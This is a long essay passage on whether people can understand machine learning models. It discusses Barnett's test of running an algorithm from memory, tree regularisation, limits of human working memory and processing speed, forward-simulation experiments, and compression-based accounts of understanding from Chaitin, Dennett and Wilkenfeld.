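A reader told Barnett that the natural dividing line is compressibility. The number-guessing tree supports this view, since people can remember the tree only because it has a short description. Barnett agreed that his notion was similar and said he would have to think longer about whether any difference was worth keeping. One commenter thought there was a difference, because a short description may exist that nobody can find in the time available, and later suggested Kt complexity, a measure that counts running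 time as well as length. Someone also objected that a person could retrain a network by hand. Barnett replied that this would make the training procedure transparent but not the model.

A commenter pointed out that any decision tree too large to memorise fails Barnett's test just as a neural network does, and Barnett agreed. Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that he hadn't wanted people to take the definition too seriously, and that he simply meant being able to operate an algorithm on paper after studying it for a while. In reply, one commenter mostly accepted the definition and treated both large trees and neural networks as uninterpretable. They objected only to combining it with the belief that decision trees are interpretable, since they could build either a large tree or a neural network from data but could not operate either from memory.

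Barnett answered that small decision trees are certainly interpretable and large ones much less so. His test is informal but gives clear results in extreme cases. Algorithms do better on it if people can remember them, regardless of whether they are decision trees or neural networks, so the results depend on human memory, which psychologists can measure.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

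Barnett considered several ways to get models that would pass. Engineers could use only algorithms that they already understand, at some cost in performance, or train a small, simple model to imitate a large one. They could also try to extract readable instructions from a trained network, which he expected to be very hard in general. He gave most attention to regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the loss function so that training favours one kind of model over another. Training then minimises

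loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is a constant that sets how much extra loss is acceptable in return for a smaller penalty. Engineers often penalise large weights, for example.

His example was tree regularisation, a method that Mike Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). It penalises a network if only a complicated decision tree can imitate it. To calculate the penalty, a computer runs the network on the training inputs and fits a decision tree to the network's outputs. It then averages the number of questions that each input passes through in this tree. This average path length is the number of questions a person would have to answer in a typical case.

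Training requires knowing how a slight change in each weight would alter the penalty. A fitted tree can't provide this, since it changes in jumps or not at all. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the surrogate, to estimate the average path length from the main network's weights. The estimate varies smoothly, and they retrained the surrogate as those weights moved away from the values it had learned from. *Beyond Sparsity* reports that one pass through the data takes 2,116 seconds without the method and 2,191 with it, an increase of less than 4%, when the time spent on the surrogate is spread over the whole of training. Barnett's objection that the method nearly doubles the training time fits only the paper's figure of 3,977 seconds, which doesn't spread the surrogate's time in this way.

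The follow-up by Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, explains why they wanted a tree. Other methods highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network, such as a few words in a text. A person can't work out the prediction from these parts without a procedure for turning them into an output, which a tree supplies. The researchers tested the method on a speech task and on medical records of patients with sepsis or HIV. Among networks simple enough for a small tree to imitate, those trained with tree regularisation were more accurate than those trained with the usual penalties on weights, and noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained on their own.

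Tree regularisation penalises the average length of a path through the tree, not the tree's size. Barnett was therefore only partly right when he cited this work in reply to readers who raised the problem of large trees, saying that it penalises them heavily. The tree of 100 questions in a row has an average path of about two questions, while every path in the seven-question tree has three. Even in a full tree, increasing the size from one question to 1,023 raises the average path only from one to ten. Tree regularisation aims at short calculations, as Lipton's definition requires, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could remember the tree.

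The tree also doesn't match the network exactly. *Beyond Sparsity* reports that the two agree on about 85 to 90% of test examples, with individual results between 81% and 93%. Barnett accepted that such a network is not, strictly speaking, simulatable, because a person with only the tree has to approximate what the network does. A commenter asked what happens if something goes wrong in one of the 10 to 15% of cases where the two differ. Barnett said he had no good response on hand. He hoped that regularisation would make networks easier to inspect in general, not that people would use the tree in place of the network.

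A computer can run the tree and the network side by side and flag the cases where they disagree. A doctor would then know when to ignore the tree, but would have no explanation in those cases, which may also be the ones that matter most. When the tree and the network give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so if the network is more accurate, all of its advantage comes from the cases where they differ.

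Agreement on the other cases is weaker evidence than it seems. If a network gives 85% of patients the same label, a "tree" with no questions that always gives that label would agree with the network 85% of the time. Two procedures can also reach the same answer through different steps, as people and the modular-addition network do.

Several readers asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree were good enough, but for harder tasks it often isn't. A commenter on *an analytic perspective on ai alignment* argued that tree regularisation seems to work only for simple tasks, and cited the speech results. In recognising certain consonants in recordings, the network scored about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The commenter added that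 this task is still far simpler than full speech recognition. A reader of Barnett's post similarly argued that any tree that classified images with decent accuracy would be large even with the penalty. Barnett conceded that tree regularisation doesn't provide both the performance of a neural network and an interpretation people can understand.

Wu and colleagues tried using several small trees where a single one fits badly. They divide the inputs into regions that mean something to experts, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care, and train the network so that a separate small tree can imitate it in each region. Doctors already expect different rules for different groups of patients, so this division may suit them. A doctor considering one patient would need only the tree for that patient's group, but anyone who wanted to know the whole model would have to learn all the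 trees.

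## How much of an algorithm people can hold and follow

A doctor who has to learn several small trees is constrained by limits on memory and attention, which psychologists have measured since the 1950s. People work around these limits by grouping what they learn, and some people can group far more than others. Computer scientists have also measured how well people follow short programs in their heads and predict the outputs of small machine learning models.

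### Working memory

Working memory is the small store in which a person keeps items while using them. The digit span test is a common way to measure it. In the version described in *Assessing the Relationship Between the Flicker Test and Cognitive Performance*, an examiner reads out digits at one per second and the person repeats them. The lists grow from two digits up to nine, and the test stops if the person fails twice in a row at the same length. People usually manage shorter lists when repeating the digits backwards, because they must rearrange the list as well as hold it.

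In 1956, the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, such as the unrelated digits 9 1 7 0 3 1 2. In 2001, Nelson Cowan estimated the limit at about four chunks, groups of items that a person stores and recalls as one unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates Cowan's figure with 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but four chunks for someone who recognises each group.

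The two estimates differ partly because of what people are free to do while they remember. Someone who hears seven digits can repeat them silently and look for familiar groups. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, Cowan's limit of three to five applies when experimenters minimize grouping and the influence of long-term memory. Chen and Cowan also prevented silent repetition, which experimenters usually do by having people say a word such as "the" over and over. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that their participants then recalled about three chunks, regardless of how long the list was or whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words learned beforehand.

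Capacity also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight for digits, nearly six for concrete words, four or five for colours, and only one or two for pictures of shaded cubes. A large chunk can be harder to remember than a small one. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which recall got worse as lists contained more items, even when the number of chunks stayed the same. In the model that best fitted these results, some chunks could break up into their parts.

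People forget items after about 15 to 20 seconds unless they rehearse them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Someone who takes ten seconds over each multiplication would lose an unrehearsed result after one or two more. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) describes an early study of this problem by Graham Hitch. A person who adds 138 and 326 in their head might start with 8 + 6 = 14, then have to remember the 4 while adding the other columns. Hitch fitted a model to people's actual mistakes, in which the chance of forgetting the 4 grows exponentially with the number of calculations since.

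### Chunks as short descriptions

Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, defines chunking as grouping or reorganising information to compress it. Her example is AWOLNASAMIA, eleven letters that many English speakers can store as the three acronyms AWOL, NASA and MIA.

The saving is easiest to see in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twelve random digits contain about 40 bits. Now suppose the twelve digits form four groups of three, and each group is one of 32 numbers the person already knows, such as 911 or 007. Five yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one number from 32, so the four groups take 20 bits, half as many. The person saves the other 20 only because they already know the 32 numbers, and someone who has never heard of James Bond would have to store 007 as three digits.

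People can sometimes find a short description on the spot. The list 2 4 6 8 7 5 3 1 has eight digits, but a person who notices the pattern only has to remember "even numbers up, odd numbers down".

Working memory doesn't seem to have a fixed capacity in bits. Eight random digits contain about 27 bits, while six words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 contain about 60. A chunk therefore seems to work like a label that takes up a place in working memory, while long-term memory supplies what it stands for. What it stands for can include other labels. *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* (Linhares, Chada and Aranha, 2011) gives the example of strokes that make up letters, which make up words, phrases and paragraphs.

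Programs have the same structure. A programmer can keep "sort the list and take the middle item" in mind as two steps, although the sorting alone may take a computer thousands of operations. The number-guessing tree has a short label like this, but the twenty-level medical tree has none unless someone finds a pattern in it.

### The same steps for a novice and an expert

Because labels depend on what a person already knows, one person's chunk may be a long list to someone else. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* notes that how much people can hold in short-term memory varies with their expertise and the complexity of the material.

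Crichton and colleagues describe an experiment by Campbell and Charness in which people memorised an eight-step procedure for squaring two-digit numbers. To square 23, one finds its distance from the nearest ten, which is 3, then subtracts and adds 3 to get 20 and 26. Multiplying these gives 520, and adding 3 × 3 gives 529. Most of the participants' mistakes came from using one intermediate result where they needed another.

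A person who knows some algebra can replace the eight steps with one line,

n² = (n + c)(n − c) + c²,

where c is the distance to the nearest ten. They can rebuild any step that they forget, and they know that the method works for every number, including three-digit ones. To someone without algebra, it is a list of eight instructions that happens to give the right answer. But even the algebraist has to keep 520 in mind while squaring the 3. Knowing why a procedure works reduces the number of instructions a person has to remember, without necessarily reducing the number of intermediate results.

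Expert programmers also rely on patterns they have seen before. Crichton and colleagues cite research in which experts traced code step by step when its structure was unfamiliar. So anyone who claims that people can understand a certain algorithm needs to specify which people.

### Ten bits per second

Speed is a separate limit. In 1952, Hick measured how long people took to choose among different numbers of options. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that their reaction times rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options. Each doubling of the options adds one bit of uncertainty and, by Hick's result, the same amount of time, so people appeared to gain information at a constant rate. Fitts later found a fairly constant rate when people reached towards targets.

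Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* surveys a much wider range of activities and estimates an average of about 10 bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* lists speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube among these activities, and compares the average with the roughly one billion bits per second that the light-sensitive cones of a single eye produce.

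*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the smaller figure measures only how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For typing, this is the number of characters per second multiplied by the information in each character. If a fast typist produces ten characters a second, and each carries about one bit because English text is so predictable, the rate is about 10 bits per second. Only differences that change the text count, so how hard the typist presses a key doesn't affect the rate.

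One reasonable objection to Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second is that it leaves out brain work that doesn't show up in the outcome. A typist also reads ahead, balances on a chair and notices when someone comes into the room. The figure therefore describes how fast people get through a task, not how fast the brain works. An average over such different activities may also be a poor guide to any particular one. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain their stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control at only 3 to 4 bits per second. Cognitive control means the processes that select what a person attends to, so this estimate may be closer to the rate of unfamiliar, deliberate work than the figure for practised typing is.

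Even at the higher estimate, a person would take in only about one weight per second, because a weight written to three digits carries about 10 bits. Reading the digit network's 26,432 weights once would take more than seven hours, longer than the few hours Barnett allowed for the blank-paper test. Reading GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters would take almost four years without sleep. If the true rate were 30 bits per second, a person could read the digit network's weights in an afternoon, but GPT-2 small's would still take more than a year.

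### Tracing a program without paper

Writing on paper removes the limit on storage, as it did for Turing's clerk. But the person calculates no faster, still makes slips, and can hold only a few items from the page in working memory at a time. A clerk with a thousand pages of correct intermediate results may therefore have no idea how they fit together.

Crichton and colleagues studied how much people can manage in their heads when tracing a program, which means working out what it does with particular inputs. For each of four experiments, they recruited 15 people online who could already trace simple Python programs, and told them not to use pen and paper.

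The first experiment tested memory alone. Participants saw ten lines such as "x = 4", each for two seconds, and then tried to recall the value assigned to each name. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Five of the 15 participants averaged nine or better in both conditions. The maximum score was ten, so the test may have underestimated the best of them.

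In the second experiment, participants had to calculate as well. They saw an eleven-line program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line after the first two defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones. A typical participant made their first mistake at about line eight. Crichton and colleagues estimate from this that participants were holding about six variables, slightly fewer than in the first experiment, but again the difference could be due to chance.

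The mistakes were of two kinds. In a substitution error, a person uses the value of the wrong variable. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, then x − b is −6, and someone who answers 1 has probably subtracted t instead. Of the 101 mistakes, 53 fitted this pattern, and the researchers counted the other 48 as calculation errors. (A caption in the paper gives the excess of substitution errors over calculation errors as 70%, but by these counts it is about 10%.) Calculation errors typically came at line three or four, and substitution errors at line seven. Part of this difference may come from the method of classification, because with more variables there are more possible swaps, and an arithmetic slip is more likely to look like one of them.

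Substitution differs from forgetting because a person who has swapped two values carries on with confidence, whereas someone who has forgotten a value knows to look it up.

The other two experiments let participants look back at the program whenever they wanted. In one, the whole program was on the screen, but each line stayed blurred until the participant pointed at it, so the researchers could record what each person looked at. In 45% of trials, people started at the top and worked down, as a computer would. In the rest, they started from the last line and looked up each value when they needed it. Those who worked backwards returned to each line 1.37 more times on average. They didn't have to memorise the program, but they still had to remember what they had been looking for and why. When the researchers divided the program into functions that participants could view only one at a time,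 the number of return visits no longer differed clearly between the two strategies.

These results are rough because each analysis included only 12 to 15 people. The programs were also random arithmetic with no purpose, which left few opportunities for chunking. Crichton and colleagues expect that people would trace a program differently if it sorted a list or solved some other familiar problem. Their figure of six or seven variables is best read as the capacity of a person who has found no pattern.

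### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers often use forward simulation to test whether people understand a machine learning model. The experiments below date from 2018 to 2020 and used models much smaller than today's language models.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through models step by step. The three models were a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model with a formula that turns its total into a number between 0 and 1. The neural network and logistic regression came as worksheets with blanks for every intermediate result, so participants didn't have to remember them, and they could use a search engine to calculate the final formula. Each person worked out a yes-or-no answer for one input, then said what the answer would be if one of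 the input's numbers changed slightly. For the second question, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said that they had tried properly:

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
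| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Guessing inflates the percentages in the first two columns. If everyone who made a mistake still had an even chance of giving the right answer, only about 54% of participants calculated the tree's answer correctly, 27% the logistic regression's and 20% the network's. The network's 54% on the changed input is statistically no better than guessing. Some people had just completed every step of the network's calculation correctly and still couldn't say what a small change to the input would do.

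Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs in running each model. At every question in a tree, it looks up a value, compares it with a threshold and checks whether it has reached an end point. In one tree, an input that reached an end point early took 17 operations, and another took 32. People needed more time as the count rose, and some spent over half an hour on a single neural network, but accuracy clearly fell with the count only for trees. The researchers suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations. Only neural networks were that large, however, so the difficulty could come from the type of model rather than the number of operations. A clerk who made one mistake in every thousand steps would complete 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. The participants, who were paid $3.50 for an online survey, evidently made mistakes more often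 than that or misread the instructions.

The number of operations is only one measure of how complicated something is for a reader. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several others in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien could be given dairy or vegetables if it was calm, or if it was grumpy on a rainy day. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change in the alien's situation would make a given recommendation right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions.

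Lage and colleagues found that new concepts, meaning terms defined in one line and used in others, slowed people down most. Going from one such term to five added about 20 seconds to each answer. Making the rules longer added about 10 seconds, and repeating the same conditions in more rules made little difference. An earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that extra lines slowed people most, so it isn't settled which matters more. In both versions, complexity affected speed much more than accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first, and had used practice questions to screen out most people who found the task too hard.

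People were roughly 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules stated a long condition in full than when they used a name for it. The researchers had expected names to help, because a name saves the reader from working through the same condition every time. The result seems to count against the idea that shorter descriptions are easier to understand. But the names were new, and each appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had to learn it and had little chance to benefit. The experiment measured the effect of new names in the first few minutes of use, whereas a doctor who has used the word "sepsis" for years reads it faster than a list of the signs that define it.

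In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked whether being able to predict a model's output helps people to use the model well. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, but the researchers made both versions give the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so that only the presentation differed.

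The version with two features and a visible formula was by far the easiest to predict. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, a rule people can learn after a few examples. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula with eight features predicted the model's output less accurately than those who saw no formula.

People didn't use the model better when they could easily predict its answers. They followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the hidden one with eight features, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's answers. The researchers then showed them an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula added over a million dollars for bathrooms alone. Those who could see the formula corrected the resulting price less than those who couldn't. The same thing happened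 in the second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. That explanation fits their results and what psychologists have found about working memory, but the experiments don't measure what participants were paying attention to.

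Many models are too large for anyone to follow their formulas, so researchers write programs that produce explanations of individual decisions. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation help people predict a model's behavior. Their 32 participants, all students with some training in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses about two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

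The students first made predictions without explanations, then predicted the same cases again with explanations, so any improvement had to come from the explanations. Unlike Barnett's test, this one guarded against students simply judging the film review correctly. The model was wrong in half of the test cases, so those students would match it only half of the time.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, a method that approximates the model near one input with a simple linear formula, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points from about 71%. When students had to predict the effect of changing an input, explanations that showed a similar stored example raised accuracy by nearly 10 points from about 63%. Both estimates have a margin of error of about nine points. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual statistical threshold by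 luck, so both results need repeating.

One of their failures shows why explaining one decision may not help people predict the next. A model had rated a review positive, and one method gave a single word, "bittersweet", as the reason. In the test, that word and two others were replaced, and participants had to predict whether the rating would change. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help with the edited review. Across all the methods, seven of 13 responses to this case were right.

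The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's decision. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions, although their data couldn't rule out a modest link. An explanation that combined several methods was among the most highly rated but didn't clearly help anyone predict the model's decisions. People's sense that they understand a model may therefore be a poor guide to whether they can predict it.

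### Right answers and understanding

Like Turing's clerk, someone who fills in Slack and colleagues' worksheet can reach the right answer by following instructions without understanding the algorithm. Questions about a changed input are harder to answer this way, because the person has to know which parts of the calculation matter. Lage and colleagues' participants also found these questions the hardest. They took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to choose a recommendation, and got more of them wrong.

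Forward simulation can also underestimate people's understanding. People who know how Monte Carlo tree search works would fail this test because the calculation is too long, which is also why they fail Lipton's time limit.

Crichton and colleagues separate tracing, which is finding the value of f(1), from comprehension, which is knowing what f(x) is for any x. A person can reason about a program without choosing an input. For example, if x is greater than 0 and y = x + 1, then y is greater than 1. None of the four forward-simulation studies asked participants for a general statement like this, such as that a model could never give a certain answer. Research that Crichton and colleagues cite found that students who trace programs well tend to do better on comprehension questions, but good students may simply be better at both.

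The apartment experiments contain an example of general understanding that the participants' predictions didn't measure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment themselves. They could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms in a small apartment, and they write that this would have been harder to discover if the model were hidden. Participants who saw the formula had the same two numbers, but they had a series of apartments to price, and nobody had asked them to look for cases where the model would fail.

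## Short description as the test of understanding

A person who remembers 2 4 6 8 7 5 3 1 as "even numbers up, odd numbers down" has found a description shorter than the list. That description exists whether or not anyone notices it, and mathematicians can define the length of the shortest description of something without mentioning anyone's memory. Several scientists and philosophers have proposed that understanding a thing means having a short description of it.

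### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in a chosen general-purpose programming language that prints x and then stops. It is never much greater than the length of x because, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) points out, an instruction to print x, followed by x itself, always works. It can be far smaller, as with a string of a million zeros, which a program can print using only a short loop and the number 1,000,000.

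Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c has a program more than c bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For two languages U and V,

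K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter, a program written in U that runs programs written in V. The interpreter is the same for every x. If it takes 100,000 bits, it hardly matters for a string whose shortest program has a billion bits, but it matters a great deal for a short string.

Any one picture can be given a short description by inventing a language in which the letter A prints it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, considers this trick for pictures made of 900 black or white dots and replies that the names have to belong to a general system. A system that can name every such picture needs names of up to 900 bits, as long as a list of the dots. The choice of language matters more for people, whose "language" includes everything they already know. People can remember only very short descriptions, so this background may decide whether they have a short one at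 all, as it does with 007.

No program can work out K(x) for every x. To prove this, suppose that such a program, P, exists, and use it to build a program V that does the following:

1. Go through all strings in order of length, and alphabetically within each length.
2. Use P to find the complexity of each one.
3. Stop at the first string whose complexity is greater than V's own length, and print it.

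Suppose V, including its copy of P, is 10,000 bits long. It must eventually find a string that no program of up to 10,000 bits can print, since there are only finitely many such programs. But V is itself a 10,000-bit program that prints this string, which is a contradiction, so P can't exist. Running every shorter program to see what it prints doesn't work either. As Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) explain, some of these programs never stop, and nobody can reliably tell them from programs that stop after a very long time. A short program that prints a string therefore proves that the string is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't.

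### Two tables of a million rows

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. A table giving the parity of every 20-bit string has 2^20 = 1,048,576 rows. One line can replace it: count the 1s and answer 1 if the count is odd, 0 if it is even. Suppose someone fills in a table of the same size by tossing a coin for every row. The two tables differ only in the column of answers, which is 1,048,576 bits long. The chance that any program more than 100 bits shorter than the coin-tossed column can produce it is less than one in 10^30.

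Looking up an answer is equally easy in either table, because the rows are in numerical order and twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find any row. But someone who knows the parity rule doesn't need the parity table. They can also correct a misprint in it, extend it to strings of 21 bits, and say without looking anything up that changing any one digit of an input changes the answer. Someone who memorised the random table could do none of this, because none of the million facts they knew would help them with any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast between knowledge, which can consist of isolated items, and understanding, whose objects seem more structured and interconnected.

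A table that looks random might still follow a rule that nobody has noticed. According to *Epistemology as Information Theory*, it takes a theory of N bits to prove that an N-bit program is the shortest one for its output. To prove that the table has no shorter description, mathematicians would therefore need axioms about as long as the table.

### Chaitin, Dennett and Wilkenfeld

The boldest version of the thesis is Chaitin's claim that comprehension is compression, made in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity* (2002). Chaitin, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates the observations, and the smaller the program, the better the theory. He finds the idea in Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that whatever follows an extremely complex rule passes for irregular. Any finite set of facts has a theory that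 simply lists them, but it is as long as the facts themselves and explains nothing. In an essay for the journal *Inference*, Chaitin compares it to covering a ten-dollar debt with another ten-dollar debt. He requires the program to reproduce the data exactly but sets no limit on how long it runs.

To work out in what sense beliefs are real, the philosopher Dennett began with simpler patterns. He proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than listing every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This is a test of whether there is a pattern to understand, not of whether anyone understands it. The parity table, for example, contains a real pattern even if everyone who uses it just looks up the answers.

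Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, makes the thesis a claim about people. On his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. His logic students, having just crammed, may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he has never memorised. But he can rebuild the derivation from some basic facts and rules he remembers, and he holds that understanding consists of this ability.

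For algorithms, the argument behind these views goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who can only look up or calculate an algorithm's answers one at a time does not yet understand it.
2. A person who does understand it can produce many of its answers, and general facts about them, from something much smaller than a list of the answers.
3. They can do this only if the algorithm's behaviour has a description much shorter than the list.
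4. So people can understand only algorithms whose behaviour has a short description.
5. Anyone who has such a description and can draw answers from it has everything that understanding requires.
6. So to understand an algorithm is to have a short description of it and be able to use it.

The random table and Turing's clerk both support premise 1. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because whatever the person uses to produce the answers is a description of them. Most of the disagreement is about premises 2 and 5.

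### Understanding without a short description

Wilkenfeld discusses an apparent counterexample to premise 2. His six-year-old daughter understands why he is late home when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she can't derive anything else from this fact. He replies that his account only ranks people by how well they understand. His spouse, who has been stuck in meetings before, can infer more about what happened and so understands his lateness better. This ranking seems right, but it still allows the daughter some understanding without any compression. The example is a weaker objection when applied to algorithms, because most algorithms give many answers, and a person who knew only one of them would hardly claim to understand the algorithm.

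Science sometimes seems to increase understanding by making things more complicated, as when physicists explained heat by the motion of huge numbers of molecules. Wilkenfeld answers that the physicist doesn't hold all the complexity of the gas in mind, but remembers general principles and works out details when needed. He adds that a mental state too complicated for anyone to be in can't be what people mean by a person's understanding. It follows that understanding has to fit in a mind, but not that it has to compress anything. Someone who memorised the first hundred rows of the random table would have something much smaller than the table without having compressed it.

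The random table is a less clear case than it seems. Chaitin, in *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, calls data incomprehensible if no program substantially smaller than the data produces them. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* objects that random sequences are extremely easy to describe if people want only the statistics. "Each answer came from the toss of a fair coin" is a very short description. A person who knows it can't give the answer in any particular row, but they know how the table was made, that about half the answers are 1s, and that looking for a rule is a waste of time. So premise 2 holds in this case only if a short description may leave out the individual answers.

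### Short descriptions without understanding

Premise 5 is harder to defend. The digit network is already a very short description of its own behaviour. Its 26,432 weights take up about 846,000 bits at 32 bits each, whereas a table of its answers to every black-and-white picture would have 2^784 rows. If any description much shorter than the table were enough, everyone who had a copy of the network and could do arithmetic would understand it. The description therefore has to be short enough for a person to hold in mind, as Wilkenfeld requires.

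Even among descriptions that people can hold in mind, the shortest isn't always the best. Logicians usually write "not", "and" and "or" as separate symbols, but one symbol, the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. A|B means that A and B are not both true, so "not A" becomes A|A, and "A and B" becomes (A|B)|(A|B). A logic based on this symbol needs fewer basic notions, but its formulas are longer and most people find it harder to follow. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire proof about such a system for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. Wilkenfeld thinks most people memorise such a system rather than compress it. That defends his account, but only by taking "short" to mean short for a particular kind of reader, which is not what Kolmogorov complexity measures.

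Dennett's main example raises a different difficulty. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is on or off. At each generation, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns or stays off. Patterns on the grid can form a Turing machine, so a large enough pattern, of perhaps 10^13 cells, could play chess. Someone who knew only the rule and the starting pattern could predict every cell perfectly, but to find the next chess move they might have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. Someone who recognised the pattern as a chess program could often guess the move in their head.

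A defender of the thesis can say that the person with the rule has compressed only half of the problem, since they still have a list of trillions of cells for the starting pattern. But suppose they had a short program for generating the starting pattern too. They would still have no practical way of finding the move, and might never suspect that the cells were playing chess. Chaitin's version would credit them with comprehension, because he ignores running time. Wilkenfeld's would not, because they can't produce the information that anyone wants. (Some measures count running time as well as length.)

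Wilkenfeld's requirement also helps with Aaronson's question about whether a laptop counts as part of a person's ability. A scientist whose computer has crashed may still know what kind of result to expect and how to set up the calculation. Someone who only knows which button starts the program understands little, because the short description and the means of using it are in the machine.

### Go and balloons

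Lillicrap and Kording applied the idea of compressibility to neural networks in 2019, in a paper addressed to neuroscientists. They claimed that nobody had so far managed to understand a complex system without a compact description, but didn't claim to prove that understanding requires one. Their three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knew a compact way even to judge how good a Go position is. They thought that unbeatable Go would need so many rules that people can't know the number, and that a player who had learned any small set of them would still have much to gain from the rest. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, but Lillicrap and Kording thought these attempts had largely failed.

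They illustrate the difficulty by counting games. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, or about 10^1600 if one counts only reasonably probable ones, with 800 moves and 100 options for each. A fact that rules out half of all games is therefore almost useless. (Their formula for the number left, 10^(10^(48 − log 2)), is actually the square root of the total. Half the total is 10^(10^48 − 0.3), so their point is even stronger than they say.)

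By Kolmogorov's measure, however, perfect play in Go is highly compressible. A rule against repeating positions makes the game finite, so a short program that works backwards through every possible game would play it perfectly, if any computer could finish running it. But as far as anyone knows, perfect play has no short description that someone can use.

Lillicrap and Kording's other main example is also hard to compress in Kolmogorov's sense. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could derive these facts from a few principles. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and, by the paper's cited estimates, may know megabytes of information about each. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working model of human abilities comes from a complicated world,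 and that communicating such a model to another person is presumably hopeless. They expect more success where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves.

If the argument is right, everything such a system knows probably can't be described briefly. But the system could still combine a long list of facts with a short procedure for using them. A person can understand how a dictionary works without knowing most of the words in it. Lillicrap and Kording give no reason to think that trained networks separate facts from procedure this neatly, but they also don't show that networks can't.

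Their claims about networks also reflect the state of research in 2019. They reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that people could make no sense of even the compressed versions. They also thought that engineers who really understood trained networks could write powerful ones directly, without training. By 2026 GPT-6 Astra had written a working Breakout network this way, but playing Breakout is much simpler than playing Go or recognising photographs.

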